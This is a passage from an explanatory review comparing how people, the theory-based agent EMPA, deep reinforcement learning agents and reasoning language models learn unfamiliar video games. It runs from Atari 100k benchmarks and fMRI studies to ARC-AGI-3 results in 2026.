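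The first two differences give EMPA an advantage, and the third makes it take more steps. The paper reports that the differences tend to balance out. This makes the averages more trustworthy, but it weakens the inference from similar efficiency to similar learning. In a fast game, a person may understand the rules as quickly as EMPA and still lose because they can't press the keys fast enough.

### Objections to the comparison

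EMPA receives ready-made symbols, whereas the networks received colour images of 64 × 64 pixels and had to learn what was in them. Vision should have been less of a burden than in Atari, because each type of object had one plain colour. The ablations are stronger evidence against attributing EMPA's advantage to the symbols alone, because the weakened versions of EMPA received exactly the same symbols and still failed at many games. The symbols might still account for a large part of the advantage. Testing this would require giving a deep RL agent the same object list and running it on the same 90 games, and the 2021 comparison included no such agent. Vicarious had made such a comparison, but only in one game and its altered versions.

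A deeper objection is that the games are written in VGDL, the language in which EMPA forms its hypotheses. An agent that starts with a list of possible rules and plays games made almost entirely from that list only has to work out which rules apply. Most of the base games did come from an existing competition, so nobody had designed them around EMPA. People also bring expectations that suit video games, since designers make games for people. But unlike EMPA as built, people can still learn when those expectations fail, for instance when outcomes vary by chance. The evidence does not answer the objection, and Tsividis and colleagues call it an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit the agent's hypotheses less closely.

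The networks' settings also meant that neither could have matched people in the first 1,000 steps, however well it learned. The DDQN began by choosing every action at random and steadily reduced the share of random actions to 10% over its first 100,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, when a person might have finished Bait, it was still choosing at random 99% of the time, and it acted mostly at random until about step 55,000. Rainbow was set to collect 20,000 steps of experience before it began to train.

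The researchers also tried reducing the DDQN's randomness over 1,000 and 10,000 steps, but the slower schedule they used worked best. That schedule may still explain a gap of fifty- or a hundredfold in a game that people finish in 1,000 steps, but it does not easily explain the gaps of more than a thousandfold on 45 games.

Tsividis and colleagues say that they did not intend these deep RL agents as rival accounts of human learning. That is a fair description of the DDQN and Rainbow, but if nobody proposes that people learn as the DDQN does, then beating it adds little to the case that people learn as EMPA does. The evidence for that has to come from how well EMPA matches people and from comparisons with more plausible rivals.

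### Sufficient or necessary?

EMPA shows that an explicit theory of objects, directed exploration and a suitable planner are enough for an agent to learn most of the 90 games in about as many steps as a person, provided that it also receives the objects ready-made.

The built-in structure is necessary only if agents without it must fail. The poor results of two model-free networks are far from enough to show this. The ablations don't show it either, because they remove parts of EMPA and don't test whether other fast learners need those parts.

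Tsividis and colleagues do not rule out that systems with less built-in structure could perform as well, and they hope other researchers will try to build them. They suggest several possible routes, including deep networks that learn a model of the environment, simulated evolution, and meta-learning, in which a system practises on many tasks until it learns new ones quickly. They suspect, though, that any system that matches people will benefit from theory-guided exploration and from keeping learning separate from planning. They leave open where people's own prior knowledge comes from.

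One way to test whether an explicit theory is necessary is to see how sample-efficient deep RL can become without one. Researchers have studied this mostly on Atari games.

### Atari in two hours

The usual test is Atari 100k, in which an agent can take 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step is one action held for four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or about 1.9 hours of play, per game. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced the test in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019).

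Because the games use very different scoring systems, researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. In Frostbite, random play earns about 65 points and DeepMind's tester averaged 4,335, so an agent with 2,200 points would have a normalised score of 0.5.

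Kaiser and colleagues' agent, SimPLe, learned to predict the next screen image and then practised on those predictions. Its median score over the 26 games was only about 0.14. Two years later, EfficientZero, from Ye, Liu and colleagues' *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), became the first agent to exceed the human reference on both the mean and the median. It learns a neural network model of the game and uses it to search ahead. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues' BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), came close to EfficientZero's performance without planning. BBF learns action values, as DQN does, but it uses a much larger network, trains more often on stored experience and periodically resets some of its weights.

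Wang, Liu and colleagues improved on both in *EfficientZero V2* (2024). Burchi and Timofte's TWISTER, presented in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), set a record among agents that practise inside a learned model but do not search ahead while playing.

| Agent | Year | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
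| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| TWISTER | 2025 | 1.62 | 0.77 |

The mean overstates how well these agents typically play, because a few games that reward a machine's quick reflexes can raise it a great deal. BBF scored about 371 points in Breakout, against about 30 for the human reference, which gives a normalised score of nearly 13. This one game contributes about half a point to BBF's mean of 2.25.

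IRIS, a 2023 agent that also practises inside a learned model, is an even clearer example. Its mean score is slightly above 1, which sounds like human level, but its median is 0.29. According to the online essay *part1 from cognitive science to biology*, IRIS outperformed humans on 10 of the 26 games. The essay gives a mean of 1.46 for DIAMOND, a later agent of this type.

Frostbite, where this line of work began, remains hard for some of these agents. After two hours, IRIS scored about 259 points, while the people in the 2017 experiment averaged 356 in their first game. BBF scored about 2,385 points, little more than half of the tester's average. In Private Eye, a detective game in which rewards are far apart, BBF scored about 40 points, compared with a human reference score of nearly 70,000.

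Even so, deep RL has improved greatly. In Frostbite, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's average after 924 hours, while BBF passed 50% after two hours. Judging by the best median scores, deep RL can now match a practised human on a typical Atari 100k game after about the same amount of play. The remaining gap is mostly in the first minutes of play, when people in the 2017 experiment did most of their learning, and in games where reward is hard to find. Atari 100k probably understates the difficulty of finding reward, because Kaiser and colleagues chose games in which existing methods could make some progress within 100,000 steps. It doesn't include Venture, for example, where people outscored even the fully trained DDQN.

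BBF provides the most direct evidence on whether a causal theory is necessary, because it has no explicit objects, rules or planner. Its results show that much of the original gap between people and deep RL came from inefficient training, and that this part of the gap could be closed without a causal theory.

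## Later tests with brain scans and language models

BBF succeeded without an explicit theory of objects, but this does not show whether people rely on one. Researchers have looked for signs of such theories in the brain.

### Looking for theories in the brain

*The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023) reports a functional MRI (fMRI) study of 32 adults. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. In the scanner, each person learned six VGDL games with nine levels each. They had 60 seconds per level and then moved on, whether or not they had won. Later levels introduced new objects and rules, so players always had something left to learn.

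The researchers used EMPA to infer the rules of each game from the person's own play. They then turned these rules into vectors. The method gives every symbol its own vector and combines these by fixed operations, so that similar sets of rules get similar vectors. Finally, the researchers tested how well the vectors predicted activity in different parts of the brain.

Tomov and colleagues found evidence that the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning, represents theories. Activity there matched changes in EMPA's theory, as did activity further back in the occipital cortex, which processes vision, and the fusiform gyrus, which helps to recognise objects. The brain's representation of the theory also became briefly stronger during these changes. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex uses a theory to predict what the person will see, and that errors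 in these predictions, computed in visual areas, cause the theory to change.

This is better evidence that people hold some kind of theory than that they hold EMPA's in particular. Many other descriptions of a game would change at the same moments, such as when a door opens or the figure dies. Those moments are also surprising, so it is hard to fully separate revising a theory from noticing something unexpected.

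The DDQN code used in the study's comparison also had seven errors, which Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reported in *Reason to Play*. Because of one error, the network could choose only two of its six actions when it explored at random. In their own analysis, EMPA's rules still predicted brain activity better than the DDQN did in 19 of 23 brain regions, but the correlations between predicted and measured activity were all below 0.01, so the difference was tiny.

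### Reasoning models on the same games

Botos and colleagues, who include Tenenbaum and Tomov, mainly wanted to test reasoning models on these games. Reasoning models are large language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. Earlier, Colas and colleagues had limited success at VGDL games with a language model that lacked this training.

The researchers tested eight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. At every step, the model received a text listing each object's colour and position, what the player was carrying and the score. It then reasoned and chose an action. Its earlier observations, actions and reasoning stayed in its context, and its weights never changed, so anything it learned about a game had to come from that record. To advance, a model had to win a level twice in a row. The researchers trimmed the human data to match this rule.

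They compared how many steps people and programs needed for their first win on each level. Their measure is the average distance, on a logarithmic scale, that one set of step counts has to shift to match the other. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 0.28 means that the step counts typically differ by a factor of about 1.3, while 0.49 means a factor of about 1.6 and 3.07 a factor of about 22.

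| Player | Distance from people in steps to a first win | Levels solved | Median steps per repeat win |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | – | 40 |

Seven of the eight reasoning models were closer to people than EMPA was in the number of steps to a first win. But this measure counts only the levels that a player won, so a model that fails the hard levels is judged only on the easy ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the closest to people on this measure but was not among the three models that solved the most levels. DeepSeek V4-Flash was the furthest from people of the eight, and it solved 59% of the levels, the second most. The best reasoning model solved about as many levels as EMPA, and both solved fewer than people.

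EMPA may also be capable of better results than it got here. Its success rate in Zelda, the game its designers had used to show how it learns, was only 13%, according to the paper's appendix. These versions of Zelda have harder levels, including some where fleeing elves carry the keys and doors, but people still won 93% of the levels.

The figure for EfficientZero V2 includes the steps it spent on three simplified practice levels for each game. The appendix reports a typical 173 steps to a first win, apparently excluding those steps, compared with 73 for people and 312 for EMPA. EfficientZero V2 had already learned the game's main rules on the practice levels, so the lower figure doesn't mean it learns faster than EMPA. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as experience of the task.

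The study also helps answer whether EMPA beat the DDQN in the 2021 comparison mainly because it received ready-made objects. Botos and colleagues gave both deep RL agents a separate map for each type of object, so the agents did not have to learn to recognize them. They also searched 256 combinations of settings for each game. The DDQN still needed far more steps than people, which suggests that being given the objects' locations is not enough for fast learning.

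### How the reasoning models learned

When the researchers switched off the models' reasoning and left only observations and actions in the record, the share of levels solved fell to between 13% and 31%. DeepSeek V3.2, the best solver, dropped from 65% to 18%. The written reasoning was therefore important to how the better models learned.

At the start of one game of Zelda, DeepSeek V3.2 had not identified which coloured object it controlled. It considered several possibilities, moved up, and saw that the dark blue object had moved. After its first win, it inferred that the goal was to carry the orange object to the green one. When a gold object later killed it, it first noted that gold might be treasure, then considered that the object might be an enemy.

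This is much like what EMPA does, with plain English in place of VGDL. The model's success is therefore evidence that designers don't have to build in a special language for explicit theories, but not that fast learners can do without such theories.

People and EMPA were better at using what they had learned. After winning a level, some reasoning models repeated their winning route exactly, including detours they had already identified as unnecessary. One route went to the door, then the key, then back to the door. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all.

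The prompts and the training data also limit the comparison with human learning. The prompt for the main results described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. The Zelda game above was played with a minimal prompt without these hints, so they are not always necessary, but they may have raised the scores. Outsiders don't know exactly what the models were trained on. VGDL and many of its games are public, so the training data may have included them, and a model trained on text about many other games will have learned that keys open doors. Replacing the objects' names with colours hides which object is the key, but the model can still use the general idea that a game may contain one.

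People have also played other games, so the models could still explain human learning despite their prior knowledge. But they are a poor test of where that knowledge comes from or how little of it a learner needs.

### Predicting brain activity

Botos and colleagues then used the models to predict brain activity in 21 of the 32 people. They gave each model the game states that a person had seen and recorded the model's internal activity just before it would have begun to answer. They fitted a statistical model to predict the fMRI signal from this internal activity, and tested it on levels they had not used for fitting. The analysis also accounted for key presses, the game and level, and the passage of time.

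The reasoning models predicted brain activity about ten times as well as the deep RL agents or EMPA's rules did. In visual areas, the best models reached correlations of 0.07 to 0.10, while the best deep RL agent stayed below 0.015. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the signal, which is within the usual range for studies of this kind because fMRI is noisy. Because no two people played the same way, it was not possible to estimate how high a correlation a perfect model would reach. Models with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the result depends on what the models learned in training.

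This result provides little evidence about whether people learn games as reasoning models do, though. The researchers took the recordings before the models had reasoned, planned or acted. Adding hints to the prompt or giving the models the full rules barely changed the predictions, and cutting the record of the game to a tenth of its length reduced accuracy only modestly. The researchers conclude that they measured a similarity in how models and brains represent the current situation, rather than in how they learn or plan.

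The comparison with EMPA is particularly unfair because it used only the rules EMPA had inferred and left out its planning and exploration. Those rules change only when EMPA learns something, while the screen changes all the time. A description of the current screen should therefore predict activity in visual areas better than the rules do, even if the person has those rules in mind, so the result doesn't overturn the findings of Tomov and colleagues. The fairer comparison is with the deep RL agents, which also processed the current screen and still predicted brain activity poorly.

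### Letting a language model write the theory

Reasoning models keep their theories in ordinary text and may apply them inconsistently. A language model can instead write the theory as a program, which a conventional planner then uses. Ahmed and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Gershman, took this approach with their 2025 agent, TheoryCoder, to get around three limits of EMPA: VGDL can express little beyond collisions, Bayesian inference over many possible rules is slow, and so is planning with EMPA's simulator.

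TheoryCoder works on two levels. The upper level contains general actions such as "move to" or "open door", each with the conditions it requires and the effects it has. The lower level is a Python program that predicts what each key press will do. Learning and planning go as follows:

1. The Python program starts out empty and predicts that nothing ever changes.
2. The agent tries some random actions and gives its wrong predictions to the language model, which rewrites the program to correct them.
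3. A planner finds a sequence of general actions that should reach the goal.
4. A second planner uses the Python program to find key presses that carry out each of these actions.
5. If the plan fails, the agent explores or has the program corrected, and tries again.

Dividing the work this way makes planning much faster. If the door is 20 steps away, the upper planner treats the walk there as a single action, and the lower planner only has to find one short route at a time.

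Python can also describe games that VGDL can't. One of TheoryCoder's tests was *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Lining up "rock", "is" and "flag", for instance, turns rocks into flags. The rules in EMPA's version of VGDL stay fixed for the whole game, so it can't represent rules that change when a word moves. TheoryCoder did substantially better at this game than language models that planned directly.

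TheoryCoder lacks some of EMPA's strengths. Its program predicts exactly one next state for each action, whereas EMPA can represent an object that moves at random. EMPA also chooses its first experiments deliberately, while TheoryCoder begins with random actions. Like EMPA, TheoryCoder receives a list of objects and their positions. Its designers also had to write the general actions by hand.

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) removed this last requirement in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*. In their agent, TheoryCoder-2, the language model writes the general actions itself after seeing a few simple examples from an unrelated toy problem. The agent keeps these actions for later games. In a simple maze game, it wrote an action for moving onto a given object, then reused it in another maze and in Sokoban.

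In these three easy games, every system succeeded, and a reasoning model working alone used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). TheoryCoder-2 did better than the other systems in harder games, where it solved complex tasks that they failed. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so its advantage over current reasoning models may be smaller.

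These results are also hard to compare with human learning, because the researchers measured sample efficiency in tokens rather than game actions. TheoryCoder-2 received a description of the goal, while EMPA and the people in the 2021 experiment had to discover the goal themselves. The results are good evidence that explicit models help a planner, but weaker evidence about how quickly an agent can learn an entirely unfamiliar game.

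### Tenenbaum's case for small models

In the *Daedalus* essay *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) argues for using language models as parts of such systems rather than as complete minds. He points out that a mouse can work out how to reach food without language, and that babies learn a great deal before they can talk. From this he infers that the ability to model the world and act on the model comes first, and that language then makes it far more powerful. He therefore thinks that building AI from language alone gets the order backwards.

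He proposes that people build a small model of each situation from pieces they remember and use it to work out what is likely, instead of relying on one enormous model of the world. In his prototypes, a language model supplies the relevant pieces and writes them as a probabilistic program, which can represent uncertainty. The prototypes then use Bayesian inference to reason with that program.

One experiment used written descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table. People judged which colour would fall off more if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into a physical simulation, and the simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier system that used pictures. In another test, people judged the strength of athletes from the results of team contests and from odd facts, such as one player having a stomach virus. The combined system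 matched their judgments more closely than a language model did by itself.

These experiments show that small, explicit models can account for some human judgments, but not that a learner must have a separate part for building such models. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and says it is an open question whether the brain works this way. He also describes uneven performance as a weakness of language models, citing GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 scored 100% on a hard high school mathematics contest but less than 75% on one for third and fourth graders. This is a fair description of GPT-5.2, but it applies much less to later models, including when they learn new games.

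### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people playing for the first time, so the test measures sample efficiency in much the same sense as the 2021 experiment.

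The best verified score on the test's semi-private games, which developers can't freely practise on, rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's systems. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the foundation revised five metrics after the launch, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

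In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Changing the setup improved the score more than increasing the reasoning effort did. With the standard setup, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum, while with the adapted one it scored over 98% even at medium effort.

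OpenAI had found the same with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

The adapted setup lets the model keep its own conclusions from move to move, but gives it no information about how the games work. Constantin's headline therefore goes too far in crediting the setup rather than the model. People also remember their reasoning between moves, so this setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

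ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan, without being given a language like VGDL. It is striking that a system free to reason in any way came so close to theory-based RL, though this doesn't prove that the symbolic models caused its success.

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the foundation's results of 4 December include this score, which the model achieved with an adapted setup. Tufa Labs won the foundation's separate competition with 72.56%, using an open-source program that can run offline.

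Machines can therefore now learn some unfamiliar games in as few actions as people, without built-in rules for those games. These machines have been trained on vast amounts of text and have no time limit for choosing each action. Real-time games remain harder for general models. In AtariBench, a test from November 2026, models that handle both images and text do worse than specialised RL agents at Atari games played in real time.
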